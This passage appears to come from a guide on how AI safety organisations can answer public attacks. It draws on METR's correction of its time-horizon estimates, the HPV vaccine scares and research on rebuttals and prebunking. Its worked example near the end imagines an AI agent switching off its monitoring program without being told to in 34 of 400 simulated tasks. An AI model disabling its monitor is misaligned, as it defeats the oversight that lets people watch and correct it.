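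An error in METR's fit had inflated the time horizons of recent models, and correcting it on 3 March lowered them by up to 20%. METR recorded the change under that date on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also links to the code and raw data. It published a longer explanation, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), on 20 March.

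In its explanation, METR also tested other choices it could reasonably have made, and most of them lowered the recent estimates further. For example, leaving out tasks that were already public cut the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks. An opponent could have used these results to argue that safety researchers exaggerate AI progress, and METR published them first.

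METR had already warned in January that the measure was imprecise. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A 20% change is small compared with that range. But the wide interval doesn't fully excuse the error, because the penalty pushed the strongest models' estimates in the same direction and so slightly exaggerated the rate of progress. If time horizons double every four months, a model whose estimate falls by 20% sits where the trend would have been about 39 days earlier. The correction therefore changes the date on which models reach a given level by weeks, and growth is still rapid.

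METR had a legitimate reason to keep about 85% of the tasks private, because publishing them all would let developers train models on the answers, which would ruin the test. Outsiders can still reanalyse the published scores, as Gus Hamilton did when he fitted one of the alternative curves that METR later included in its explanation. METR did not report an independent audit of the corrected analysis. Such an audit would be worth having if a hostile critic had found the mistake.

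### Whether admitting an error backfires

Opponents will probably quote the admission for years, as climate sceptics did with the glacier date, and staff may object to making it for that reason. In a survey of researchers discussed by LSE (2021), about a quarter had a similar worry about how others would see a public statement that they had lost confidence in one of their findings. According to the same article, such statements probably do little harm, because psychologists reacted favourably to several prominent ones. Those reactions came from colleagues, though, who are a friendlier audience than opponents.

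Experiments on the general public have had mixed results. The University of Houston's *Common* (2026) describes five experiments led by the psychologist Adam Fetterman, with a total of 2,420 participants. In one, 500 people read an invented article about a scientist whose earlier research had not held up. Across the experiments, participants placed more trust in scientists who admitted they were wrong than in those who refused to admit it or did not comment. They were also more willing to support public funding for the work of scientists who admitted their errors.

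Research on journalism is less encouraging. Nieman Lab's *The corrections dilemma* (2023) reports a study in which people who saw a news outlet's corrections understood the facts better but trusted its reporting less. News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023) recommends explaining mistakes in painful detail. Its main example is a journalist's long apology that increased the article writer's own trust, but one person's reaction is not evidence about audiences in general.

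These results are compatible because Fetterman's participants already knew that the research had failed, and the scientist could only choose how to respond, whereas readers of a news correction may be learning about a mistake they would otherwise have missed. An organisation whose critic has already published the error is in the same position as Fetterman's scientist, so it will probably lose less trust by admitting the error than by refusing to. If only the staff know about the error, a correction may well reduce trust. They should still publish it, because other people may be relying on the wrong figure and an opponent may find it later.

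The wording of an admission can also matter. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (2024), Koetke, Schumann and colleagues ran five studies with 2,034 participants and found that people trusted scientists more when they saw them as humble about what they knew. But according to *Trust in scientists hasn't recovered from COVID. Some humility could help* (2024), stressing the limits of a study's methods or results lowered trust in the research itself. In a 2016 experiment, readers thought a science blogger more honest but less expert after the blogger admitted an error. A research group should accept some loss of trust or perceived expertise, since other researchers need to know the limits of its methods.

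A correction is unlikely to persuade committed opponents, and their followers will probably be hard to win over too, so the organisation should write it for the people who use its work. The Annenberg Public Policy Center describes an experiment in which news stories about problems in science slightly reduced trust. Among people who already distrusted science, those who thought the stories typical were less likely to believe that science corrects itself. Among people with more trust, the pattern was reversed. The organisation can still make selective quotation harder by stating the size of the error in the sentence that admits it. For example, "We overstated recent models' time horizons by up to a quarter" is much harder to misuse than "Our model was wrong".

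## Deciding whether to answer, and how soon

If the check shows that the critic is wrong, the organisation still has to decide whether to say so in public. A reply can spread an obscure claim to people who would otherwise never have heard it. But while the organisation waits, the claim may reach more people, and some will have made up their minds before it replies.

### The case for silence

People who report or refute a claim can unintentionally spread it, which media researchers call amplification. For *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), Whitney Phillips interviewed dozens of journalists about their coverage of far-right groups around the 2016 US election. Many feared that their critical articles had given those groups an audience they could not have found alone. Phillips suggested that reporters cover a claim only after it reaches a tipping point, when it has spread beyond the community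 where it started. The evidence is the journalists' own judgement, since nobody knows how far the material would have spread without their articles.

Something similar may have happened in the Colombian town of Carmen de Bolívar in 2014. Schoolgirls there began fainting and struggling to breathe, and rumours blamed the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer. *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more girls developed symptoms as reporters, politicians and health officials visited the town. The attention may have spread the symptoms, although a growing outbreak would also have drawn more visitors.

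Psychologists also once worried that a correction repeating a myth might strengthen it, because people tend to believe statements they have heard before. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick tested this in 2020 with 1,718 participants, using false claims that were new to them. A week later, people who had read a claim together with its correction held no stronger misconceptions than people who had seen neither. An organisation's reply therefore probably won't strengthen belief in the accusation among people who read it. The greater risk is from second-hand accounts, such as a headline that repeats the accusation and leaves out the answer.

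Staying silent also fails to limit a campaign's publicity if other people talk about it. Joan Donovan and danah boyd pointed out in *Stop the Presses?* (2019) that editors could once deny a group publicity by agreeing to ignore it, but that this is much harder now that anyone can publish.

### The case for speed

In a 2018 study of Twitter, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral found that false news stories reached 1,500 people about six times as fast as true ones. Responding early matters because corrections rarely undo a belief completely. In laboratory studies, people often keep reasoning from a claim even after they have read and remembered its retraction.

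When a speaker stays away, the audience also hears only one side. In experiments by Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch, this did more damage than a debate in which someone answered. None of this work measures what an organisation loses by waiting a week or a year to respond. The best available evidence on delay comes from vaccination programmes, which record how many parents act on what they have heard.

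### Seven HPV vaccine scares

Ellingson and colleagues looked for every country where a safety scare had disrupted HPV vaccination. They asked experts who had worked on the national programmes to write case histories to a standard outline, and took most of the coverage figures from the WHO. The study covered Denmark, Ireland, Japan, Brazil, Colombia, India and Mongolia. In all seven, investigators later found that the vaccine had not caused the reported illnesses.

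The table gives their figures for the share of eligible girls who had received at least one dose. Brazil's figures are for Acre, the state where coverage collapsed.

| Country | Scare | Main response | Lowest coverage | Coverage in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2013–2015 | 2017–2019 | 47% (2016) | 89% |
| Ireland | 2015–2016 | 2017–2019 | 55% (2016) | 73% |
| Japan | 2013–2022 | From 2022 | Below 1% | 39% |
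| Colombia | 2014–2015 | From 2015 | 6% (2016) | 60% |
| Brazil (Acre) | 2014 | 2019 | 42% (2023) | 46% |

Mongolia halted its first project, a pilot, in 2012. It began a national programme in 2024 and then faced a second scare. India suspended its first trial projects in 2010 and launched a national programme in February 2026.

Ellingson and colleagues advise programmes to respond "within days not years", but their figures support this less directly than one might expect. Denmark launched its campaign four years after the first critical newspaper stories and has the highest coverage of the five countries. Ireland responded sooner but recovered less of the coverage it had lost. Japan waited longest and had a weak recovery, but its government had done more than stay silent.

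The harm from delay was clearer among the girls who went without the vaccine in the meantime. In *Resilience of HPV vaccine uptake in Denmark*, Hansen, Schmidtblaicher and Brewer (2020) estimated that about 26,000 fewer Danish girls had started vaccination by February 2019 than if uptake had never fallen, and that this could eventually lead to more than 180 cases of cervical cancer and 45 deaths. Delay can also do lasting harm to an advocacy group's cause, for example if the group wins back public opinion a month after the legislature has voted.

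### São Paulo and Acre

The most relevant comparison for response speed is between two Brazilian states. In 2014 eleven girls in Bertioga, São Paulo state, reported headaches, fainting and leg paralysis after vaccination. Neurologists and psychiatrists promptly examined them and diagnosed psychogenic reactions, which are real symptoms with a psychological cause. All the girls soon recovered. National media first sensationalised the story and later stressed that the cases were isolated. By 2023 São Paulo's vaccination coverage was above the national average.

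In the same year, dozens of girls in Rio Branco, the capital of Acre, developed similar symptoms, often after watching videos of other cases. Nobody filed an official report until 2018, and the health ministry did not send for psychiatrists until 2019. The psychiatrists also concluded that the symptoms were psychogenic, but most of the girls refused treatment and their mothers rejected the diagnosis. Vaccination coverage in Acre fell from 100% in 2015 to 42% in 2023, when some health workers there still preferred not to recommend the vaccine.

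Acre and São Paulo differed in more than the delay. Acre had more cases from the start, and stigma made families there less willing to accept a psychiatric diagnosis. Vaccine coverage may have fallen in São Paulo too. Vorsters, Bosch and colleagues (2020) mention in *Prevention and control of HPV infection and HPV-related cancers in Colombia*, a report of an expert meeting, that Brazil's 2014 cases reduced coverage, but they don't say where or for how long.

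The Colombian authorities responded faster than Acre's but still did badly. Their national health institute reported in February 2015, about nine months after the outbreak, that the symptoms were psychological. Many people took this as a callous denial that the girls were ill, and the programme's spokespeople received a lot of abuse. In São Paulo, doctors had examined each girl before people had settled on an explanation.

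An AI safety group can copy that part of the São Paulo response even if it decides to say nothing in public. It can start checking a claim within hours and write privately to the few people the claim affects.

### Ireland's failed reply and its alliance

Ireland began vaccinating girls aged 12 and 13 against HPV in schools in 2010. Jessop (2019), in *HPV Vaccine Working together to overcome a vaccine confidence crisis in Ireland*, reports uptake of 82% to 87% for the first five school years. In 2015 groups of parents who believed the vaccine had harmed their daughters began to publish their stories on social media. One group was called Regret (The Irish Times, *‘At least 40’ will die because of drop in HPV vaccinations*). That December a national television channel broadcast a documentary featuring some of these stories. The Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the programme, was not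 communicating on social media at the time, and uptake fell to 72%.

The HSE first responded in an organised way in September 2016, with a media launch, publicity about the vaccine's safety and effectiveness, and social media posts, according to HSE's *The decline in HPV vaccine uptake in Ireland*. Staff also joined online conversations to present the facts. Uptake fell again that school year, to about 50%. The claims had been circulating for over a year before the HSE responded, so the factual response failed, but this doesn't show whether an earlier one would have worked.

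In 2017 the HSE and its partners changed their approach:

1. They rebuilt the vaccine website, which the WHO accredited, and wrote fact sheets for schools, doctors and parents.
2. On 9 August, shortly before the school year, more than 30 organisations launched the HPV Vaccination Alliance, as Newstalk's *New alliance to tackle "unsubstantiated concerns" over HPV vaccine* (2017) reported. The members included health charities and groups for women's and children's rights. They signed a "Contract Against Cancer" that endorsed the vaccine as safe and committed them to promoting it. In Irish Cancer Society's *HPV Vaccination Alliance*, the launch statement, the society's head of advocacy said it was "only natural" for parents to be fearful.
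3. The HSE published videos of girls who had had the vaccine and of a mother with cervical cancer, and aimed its Facebook posts at areas with low uptake.
4. Its staff stopped arguing in the comments and only monitored them. Plunkett and Ryan, in *How we used social media to increase HPV vaccination rates*, explain that supporters of the vaccine then had room to speak from their own experience.

The Irish Cancer Society also offered to meet every member of parliament. Its *Political Education Campaign* explains that the society wanted politicians to have the facts ready when anti-vaccine campaigners approached them. This is one way to answer a claim without giving it more publicity.

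HPV vaccine uptake rose from 51% to 65% in a year, according to the Department of Health's *Minister for Health launches HPV Vaccine Information Campaign*. The HSE asked what parents needed and learned that they wanted more time to read about the vaccine, so schools began sending leaflets home in April, and vaccination teams waited until September or October to visit. Laura Brennan, a young woman with terminal cervical cancer, became the campaign's best-known speaker. By March 2019, the month she died, uptake was 70%, according to The Irish Times' *Laura Brennan's story is 'secret ingredient' in HPV campaign*.

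In *The Lancet*, three HSE doctors credited the alliance and the media strategy, according to The Irish Times' *Social media effort helped reverse HPV vaccination drop, experts say*. They may be right that the combined effort worked, but so much changed at once that nobody can tell how much the alliance contributed, or whether leaving the comments alone helped at all.

### Denmark's campaign

Danish family doctors began giving the HPV vaccine to girls of about 12 in 2009, and roughly 95% of eligible girls received it. From February 2013, newspapers printed stories about side effects and doctors' conflicts of interest, and uptake fell to 84% of its earlier level. On 26 March 2015, TV2 broadcast the documentary *The Vaccinated Girls – Sick and Abandoned*. Danish media published 1,329 negative articles that year, up from 140 in 2014, and uptake fell to half its original level.

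Danish health professionals answered by restating the evidence that the vaccine was safe, but Bigaard and Franceschi (2020) report in *Vaccination against HPV* that this did not restore uptake. Many citizens found the experts arrogant. Bigaard is an interested party because she works for the Danish Cancer Society, which later helped to run the successful campaign, but her account of the earlier failure matches what happened in Ireland in 2016.

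In 2016 the health authority, the Cancer Society and the Danish Medical Association began planning together. They commissioned a media analysis, a survey, focus groups and interviews. From these they learned that mothers usually made the decision, and that 14% of parents were unwilling to vaccinate and another 34% were hesitant. The planners judged that the unwilling would be hard to persuade, so they designed the campaign for hesitant mothers. They used parents' questions from an older Facebook page to prepare answers. They later closed that page because people spreading misinformation had come to dominate it.

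The partners worked with the press before the launch on 10 May 2017 because safety was the mothers' main worry. They then tried to shift the focus to cancer. Women who had had the disease told their stories, each accompanied by figures on infection and the risk of side effects. People could ask questions on a new Facebook page, which students trained in the facts about HPV monitored every day, with an experienced colleague on call.

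Unlike the Irish team, the Danes replied to people directly, but selectively. The Danish Cancer Society's *Lessons Learned Stop HPV — get vaccinated* advises that "not all comments need to be answered", since a correct answer from another parent can be more convincing. Staff who answered a rude comment were to write for the thread's silent readers rather than for the commenter.

The number of girls starting vaccination rose from 15,044 in 2016 to 31,000 in 2017 and 37,124 in 2018. Using national records for 328,779 girls, Hansen and colleagues estimated that uptake during the campaign was 109% of its original level. This was partly because older girls were catching up. Among girls who turned 12 in 2018, 46% started that year, compared with 75% before the scare.

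The two successful campaigns differed on replying to individuals, but both spent most of their effort on their own subject, cancer, and little on their opponents' claims. An organisation can do this without exposing anyone to the accusation. It is easier for a vaccine programme, whose message is simple and well proven, than for an AI safety group, whose message is a disputed forecast.

### Japan's withdrawn recommendation

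In March 2013 the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* described a teenager who had trouble walking and doing arithmetic after HPV vaccination. Parents, doctors, lawyers and politicians formed a group to represent girls with such symptoms. The government nevertheless added the vaccine to its national programme in April, and in May its advisory committee found no sign of a safety problem. In June the same committee suspended the "proactive recommendation", under which local authorities sent families reminders. The vaccine was still free to girls who asked for it.

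Japan's health ministry called the suspension temporary, but it lasted more than eight years. In December 2013 the committee concluded that the HPV vaccine had not caused the symptoms. One headline read "Committee Says It's All in Their Head", and the ministry did nothing. The same thing happened repeatedly in later years. A survey of about 30,000 people in Nagoya found no more symptoms among vaccinated girls than among others. But official guidance remained sporadic, according to *Overcoming HPV Vaccine Hesitancy in Japan* (Takahashi, Ichimiya and colleagues, 2025).

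Silence was only part of the reason HPV vaccination collapsed in Japan. The ministry had also suspended its recommendation, which parents could reasonably take as evidence that the vaccine was dangerous, and families had stopped getting reminders. *Human Papillomavirus Vaccination by Birth Fiscal Year in Japan* (Yagi, Ueda and colleagues, 2024) gives figures that help to separate the two effects slightly. In the 2020 fiscal year, with the recommendation still suspended, the ministry asked local authorities to post information about the vaccine to eligible girls. Among girls in their last year of free eligibility, the share who got a first dose rose from 1.2% in 2019 to 9.2% in 2020 and 20.3% in 2021. The 2021 rise may be partly due to the ministry's announcement, late in that fiscal year, that it would restore the recommendation.

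Information evidently helped, even after seven years, but it fell far short of restoring the 72% coverage among girls who had reached vaccination age before the suspension. An AI safety group makes a similar mistake if it takes a report offline as soon as someone attacks it. It should leave the report up unless the check has found a serious error.

### Whether the answers caused the recoveries

The comparison included no control country, so nobody knows how far coverage would have recovered without a campaign. Scares fade over time, as in Colombia, where the crisis subsided as national interest declined. Measuring recovery from the lowest year on record also favours a hopeful reading, because every other year was at least as good.

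Other changes happened at the same time. Colombia stopped vaccinating in schools after the scare, which made the vaccine harder to get and partly explains the fall in uptake to 6%. In November 2017, Denmark switched to a vaccine covering more types of the virus. Fewer girls than expected had started vaccination in September and October, and unusually many started in November, so some parents may have been waiting for the new vaccine.

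The choice of countries is a more serious problem for the advice about speed. Ellingson and colleagues left out the United Kingdom, which had a scare, because its coverage did not fall. If a fast answer can stop a scare from doing damage, the best examples would be countries like the United Kingdom. Panama may be another, since its officials worked with journalists to respond quickly to news of the Colombian outbreak, and Vorsters and colleagues blame its later shortfall in coverage on a vaccine shortage. These cases are suggestive, but nobody has compared them systematically with the seven countries.

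The experts who wrote the case histories had worked on the programmes they described, so they knew them in detail but also had a reason to think well of their own campaigns. Ellingson and colleagues acknowledge that the histories rely on expert recollection. The Danish uptake figures are more reliable because they come from a national register, but they cannot show why mothers changed their minds.

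Most of the parents also differed from the opponents an AI safety group may face. Their daughters were ill, and they wanted an explanation. Some of the groups were organised, and one in Ireland exchanged speakers with similar groups in Japan and Denmark. Even so, a campaign that reassures frightened parents may have no effect on a super PAC, which can buy more advertisements when its first ones stop working. The Danish campaign's choice of audience still applies. An AI safety group needs to reach the legislators, journalists or researchers who have heard the claim and are still undecided. It does not need to convert the people running a campaign against it, just as the Danish campaign did not need to convert the 14% who were unwilling.

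### A break-even rule

A short calculation can illustrate the trade-off between silence and reply, though no study has measured the numbers used here. Let *r* be the number of people the attack has already reached, and *a* the number a reply would newly expose to it. Let *s* be the share of *r* who see the reply, and *m* the share of the damage that the reply removes in someone who sees it.

Count the damage to each person who hears only the attack as 1. If the organisation stays silent, the total is *r*. If it replies, the total among the original audience falls to *r*(1 − *sm*), but the new audience adds *a*(1 − *m*). Replying is better when the second total is smaller than the first, which works out as

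a/r < s·m/(1 − m)

Suppose 40% of the original audience sees the reply and it removes half the damage. Then *s* = 0.4, *m* = 0.5 and the limit is 0.4. The organisation should reply only if the reply would expose fewer than 40 new people to the claim for every 100 who have already heard it.

A post seen by 2,000 people might say that an AI safety group faked a test result. If the group answers in a newsletter that brings the claim to 30,000 new readers, *a*/*r* is 15, far above the limit. The newsletter would be worth sending only if it removed more than 97% of the damage. The group should instead keep its answer on file and give it to anyone who asks. Articles on Acutus, the AI-written news site that few people seem to have read, would usually have fallen into this class.

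Suppose that a national newspaper repeats the accusation to 2 million people, and that a public reply would expose another 200,000 to it. The ratio of new to existing exposure is 0.1, so the group should answer. Doing so reduces total damage by only 15%, from 2 million to 1.7 million.

The result depends heavily on *s*, and 0.4 may be too high. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tracked Americans' web browsing around the 2016 election and found that fact-checks almost never reached the people who had read the false articles. If only 5% of the newspaper's readers saw the reply, the limit would drop to 0.05 and the group would do better to stay out of the news. It could still ask the newspaper for a correction or write to the people who matter most, because both raise *s* without adding much to *a*.

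Given what Ecker and colleagues found, the rule is probably too cautious about new readers who see the full reply, but it is not cautious enough about those who see only a headline. It also gives every reader equal weight, which few organisations should do. A research group might count only the scientists, journalists and officials who use its work, and an advocacy group might count only undecided legislators and their staff. For the advocacy group, a post with 2,000 readers is a large attack if 50 of them work for the committee handling the bill.

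Since *r* changes from hour to hour, the group should draft its reply at once and check the claim's reach again later that day, the next day and two days after that. It should publish the reply if the ratio falls below the limit, or if the claim crosses Phillips's tipping point, for example when a reporter outside the original circle asks about it. If a vote or hearing is scheduled, that date is the deadline. The rule does not apply when the critic is right, because the group then has to publish a correction anyway.

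### When to stop replying

A second reply usually does less good than the first, because the people who were easiest to persuade have already changed their minds. If the second reply removes only a tenth of the remaining damage and still reaches 40% of the audience, the limit falls from 0.4 to about 0.04, and almost any new publicity would make matters worse.

It is reasonable to stop after one full public answer and one follow-up addressing any factual objections to it. After that, staff should link to the published answer when someone asks, and otherwise not respond when the attacker repeats the claim. They should reply again only if the critic produces new evidence or the claim reaches an important audience that has not seen the answer. It helps to agree on this before the first reply, since the person under attack will nearly always want to answer once more.

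## Writing and delivering a rebuttal

An organisation that decides to reply in public must choose an argument, a tone and a speaker. Psychologists have tested some of these choices in randomised experiments, most of them about vaccines.

### Facts or methods

In 2019 Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch published six experiments with 1,773 participants in Germany and the United States. Five concerned a vaccine against dysomeria, a fictitious disease, and one concerned climate change. Participants read or heard a discussion with a "science denier", someone who rejects well-established findings. In one, the denier argued that nobody could expect people to accept a vaccine that was not 100% safe.

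The researchers randomly assigned participants to four conditions. In the first, nobody answered the denier. In the second, an advocate for science gave a topic rebuttal, explaining, for example, that independent laboratories check every batch of the vaccine. In the third, the advocate gave a technique rebuttal, pointing out that the denier was demanding the impossible, since no medical treatment is completely safe. In the fourth, the advocate gave both rebuttals. Participants rated their attitude to vaccination (or climate action) and their intention to act before and after the discussion.

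| Comparison | Attitude (*g*) | Intention (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| After the discussion, compared with before | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| An advocate replied, compared with no reply | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Topic rebuttal, compared with no topic rebuttal | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Technique rebuttal, compared with no technique rebuttal | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Both rebuttals, compared with only one | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |

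The figures for each type of rebuttal are lower than those for having an advocate at all because many people in the comparison groups had also heard a rebuttal. Those who got no topic rebuttal included some who got a technique rebuttal, and vice versa.

Combining the two kinds of rebuttal had no detectable benefit over using one. The 95% confidence interval for attitude ran from −0.04 to 0.32, so a modest benefit is still possible, but a speaker with thirty seconds of airtime can reasonably choose one. Either kind limited the damage but did not fully undo it. In five of the six experiments, attitudes and intentions were usually lower after the discussion than before it, even when an advocate had replied.

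Rebuttals helped most among US conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines, the groups that the denier had influenced most. These subgroup results are only suggestive, and the pattern for conservatives did not appear in the German samples.

Schmid and Betsch thought technique rebuttal was especially worth learning because the same five methods recur across subjects: fake experts, conspiracy theories, impossible expectations, selective evidence, and misrepresentation or false logic. A speaker can prepare an answer to each, but has to learn new facts for every topic.

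### Losing one's temper

*Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023) tested whether a hostile rebuttal is as persuasive as a calm one. In four experiments, 3,226 US adults read an invented social media exchange about the dysomeria vaccine or genetically modified food. In the hostile versions, the speaker swore, insulted the other person and wrote some words in capitals, but made the same arguments.

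Compared with no reply, a calm rebuttal improved attitudes by *d* = 0.53 and intentions by 0.42. A hostile one improved them by 0.39 and 0.34. In a direct comparison, hostility reduced the effect on attitudes by only 0.13, and its effect on intentions was too small to distinguish from zero. But hostility lowered the perceived competence of the advocate's comments by 0.80, a large effect. When the denier was rude, the denier's comments also seemed less competent, by a similar amount.

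An advocacy spokesperson's reply is therefore probably still useful even if they snap at an opponent. Snapping is riskier for a researcher, because other people use the research only if they think the researcher is competent. It may also do more harm than these experiments suggest. The advocate in them appeared to be an ordinary social media user, and Schmid and Werner note that audiences might react differently to a doctor or an official spokesperson.

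### Telling people where the evidence lies

Broadcasters often create false balance by inviting one speaker from each side, even when nearly all the evidence supports one of them. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* found that falsely balanced articles about climate change lowered readers' estimates of how much scientists agree.

*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested two ways to reduce the influence of science deniers. In three experiments, 887 German students watched a mock television debate about the dysomeria vaccine. The first approach was to outnumber the deniers. Some students saw three advocates and three deniers, while others saw five advocates and one denier. The extra advocates made no reliable difference, even in the third experiment, where all of them spoke. This may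 be because the students treated the advocates, who all worked for the same agency, as a single source.

The second remedy was a short text, shown before the debate, that explained false balance without saying whether the coming debate was an example. In both experiments that tested it, the text reduced the damage to students' intention to get vaccinated and to their confidence in the vaccine, but it protected their general attitude in only one. The effects were small. The text helped whether or not an advocate then answered the denier.

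An AI safety group can appeal to expert agreement only where it exists. If three independent laboratories have reproduced a test result, the group should say so. But experts disagree about its forecasts of people losing control of AI, so giving both views equal time in a programme is not false balance.

### What became of the backfire effect

The "backfire effect" refers to a correction strengthening the false belief it was meant to correct. One version is the old worry that repeating a myth makes people believe it. Researchers also suggested that too many counterarguments might overwhelm people, or that people might defend a myth harder if the correction threatened their worldview.

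Later tests, such as the one by Ecker and colleagues on repetition, mostly failed to find any of these effects. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (2020) reports that the only direct test of the number of counterarguments found the opposite, that a larger number of relevant counterarguments generally reduced misconceptions further. It also concludes that the worldview backfire effect is not robust or widespread. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* used better measures to repeat a 2017 study in which vaccine corrections had apparently backfired, and could not reproduce the result.

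Some of the original backfire findings may have come from unreliable survey questions. If people answer a question differently from one day to the next, some will appear by chance to believe a myth more strongly after reading a correction. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, found that backfire was closely linked to unreliable measurement.

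One exception needs more research. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes three experiments in which 1,156 participants saw corrections of claims that were new to them. The corrections did not backfire immediately or after a week, but there was mixed evidence that they might backfire when people doubted them. This matters for an organisation under attack because its opponents are trying to make people doubt what it says.

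Researchers have also disagreed about how well corrections of science misinformation work. A meta-analysis of 75 studies concluded that they were unsuccessful on average (*d* = 0.11). *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) disputed this interpretation. The original team's *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) defended the analysis but put the effect at *d* = 0.39, similar to what Schmid and Betsch found for a single rebuttal.

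### Prebunking

Prebunking usually warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then shows them a weak example and explains what is wrong with it.

Researchers agree that people who have had this training label more false headlines as false, but disagree about whether these people have become better at telling true from false or are calling more of everything false, including accurate news. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier studies of inoculation games and found only the second effect. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, reported a similar side effect from fact-checks and media literacy tips among 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

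Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, replied with data from 33 experiments and 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious of news in general. But Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group, so they may share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot. Another meta-analysis, of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, found that inoculation did not improve people's ability to tell true from false.

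*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) supports the more hopeful view. The experiment tested briefings on about 750 US adults, some of whom learned about common misleading strategies. The briefings that covered these strategies were longer, and more people dropped out of the groups that received them (15%, against 8% in the others), so those who stayed may have been more patient readers.

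The effects fade at different speeds depending on the format. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants. Participants read a message about the scientific consensus on climate change, played a game about misleading techniques, or watched a short video about emotional manipulation. The table shows the effect size (*d*) in each case. The reminder came after 8 or 9 days.

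| Format | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not reported for this test | 0.23 | 0.44 with the best reminder |

Resistance lasted longest in people who remembered the content. The most effective video reminder explained again how to spot manipulation, while one that only repeated the warning about misinformation had almost no effect. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, similarly reports that effects last at least a week, and three months or more with reminders.

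Tests on real social media are harder to interpret. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) describes a field study on Instagram that showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 young adults in the United Kingdom. In a one-question quiz, 60% of those who had seen the video recognised manipulation in a headline, compared with 38% of a control group. A gap of about 22 points remained five months later. But the groups were not fully random, and only about 1% of users answered. The video group also included only people who had watched at least half of the video, so they may have been more attentive than the control group anyway.

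In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) targeted 967,640 accounts on Twitter, now X, with advertisements containing either a prebunking video or an unrelated one. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or shared. However, only about 7.5% of the accounts were exposed to an advertisement, so the result does not show that the video failed.

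When an AI safety group publishes a study, it could send legislators and journalists a short note that names the one misreading it expects and explains why that reading is wrong. It should repeat the explanation shortly before a vote or hearing. The note should concern a specific claim, since a general warning about "industry critics" might lead people to dismiss correct criticism. The group has little reason to train the general public.

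### Where the experiments stop helping

Most participants in the rebuttal experiments were online volunteers, who answered right after reading a single exchange. They had no existing opinion about dysomeria, whereas a legislator may have listened to lobbyists on AI for months. The experiments measured what people intended to do, and nobody knows how many would have done it.

We can also learn little from these experiments about subjects on which experts disagree. The denier in them was always wrong, so naming the technique was always fair. Suppose an industry group argues that Congress should not restrict AI until someone proves that it could cause a catastrophe. A safety group could call this an impossible expectation, but how much proof Congress should need before it passes a law is partly a question of values, and the industry group is entitled to its answer. Safety groups should keep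 technique rebuttals for matters that people can check, such as what a study did. When they defend a forecast, they should give their reasons and say how uncertain they are.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI safety laboratory gives an AI agent 400 simulated office tasks while a monitoring program records what it does. In 34 of them, the agent switches the monitor off without being told to. In another 50 tasks, the laboratory orders the agent to switch off the monitor, to check that the test can detect this. It reports the two sets of results separately. An opponent then posts a screenshot of the order and claims the study is fake because the researchers told the AI to misbehave.

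A topic rebuttal could read:

> In our study, an AI agent switched off its monitor in 34 of 400 tasks in which nobody had told it to. The order in the screenshot comes from 50 other tasks, which we ran to check the test and did not count in the result. All 450 transcripts are on our website. The tasks were simulated, so we can't say how often this would happen in a real office.

A technique rebuttal could read:

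> This screenshot is cherry-picked. It shows an order we gave in 50 tasks to check our test. We didn't give that order in the 400 tasks that produced our result, and the agent still switched off its monitor in 34 of them.

The topic version is better for researchers and officials, who will want the transcripts and the study's limits. The technique version is better for people who found the screenshot convincing, because it explains how a genuine image misled them. The technique version still needs the numbers, because without them "cherry-picked" is only an accusation. Neither version accuses the opponent of lying, because the opponent may have misread the study.

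If the opponent had instead said that the 400 tasks made switching off the monitor unusually tempting, that would be a reasonable scientific objection. The laboratory should then explain how it chose the tasks and, if it can, repeat the test with more ordinary ones.

### Who should reply, and where

Someone who worked on the study should give the topic rebuttal, because the next question will probably be about the method. Schmid and Betsch suggest that communication specialists may be more comfortable with technique rebuttals, so an advocacy group can give those, provided it quotes the result exactly and doesn't generalise from 34 simulated tasks to AI as a whole.

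If the audience already distrusts the laboratory, an outside researcher who has read the transcripts is probably a better choice to deliver the rebuttal. This is a judgement based on mixed evidence about corrections that audiences doubt, as Schmid and his colleagues did not test which kind of speaker persuades best. Outnumbering opponents did not help, which suggests that one informed outsider is enough and that the laboratory should not delay its reply to collect more signatures.

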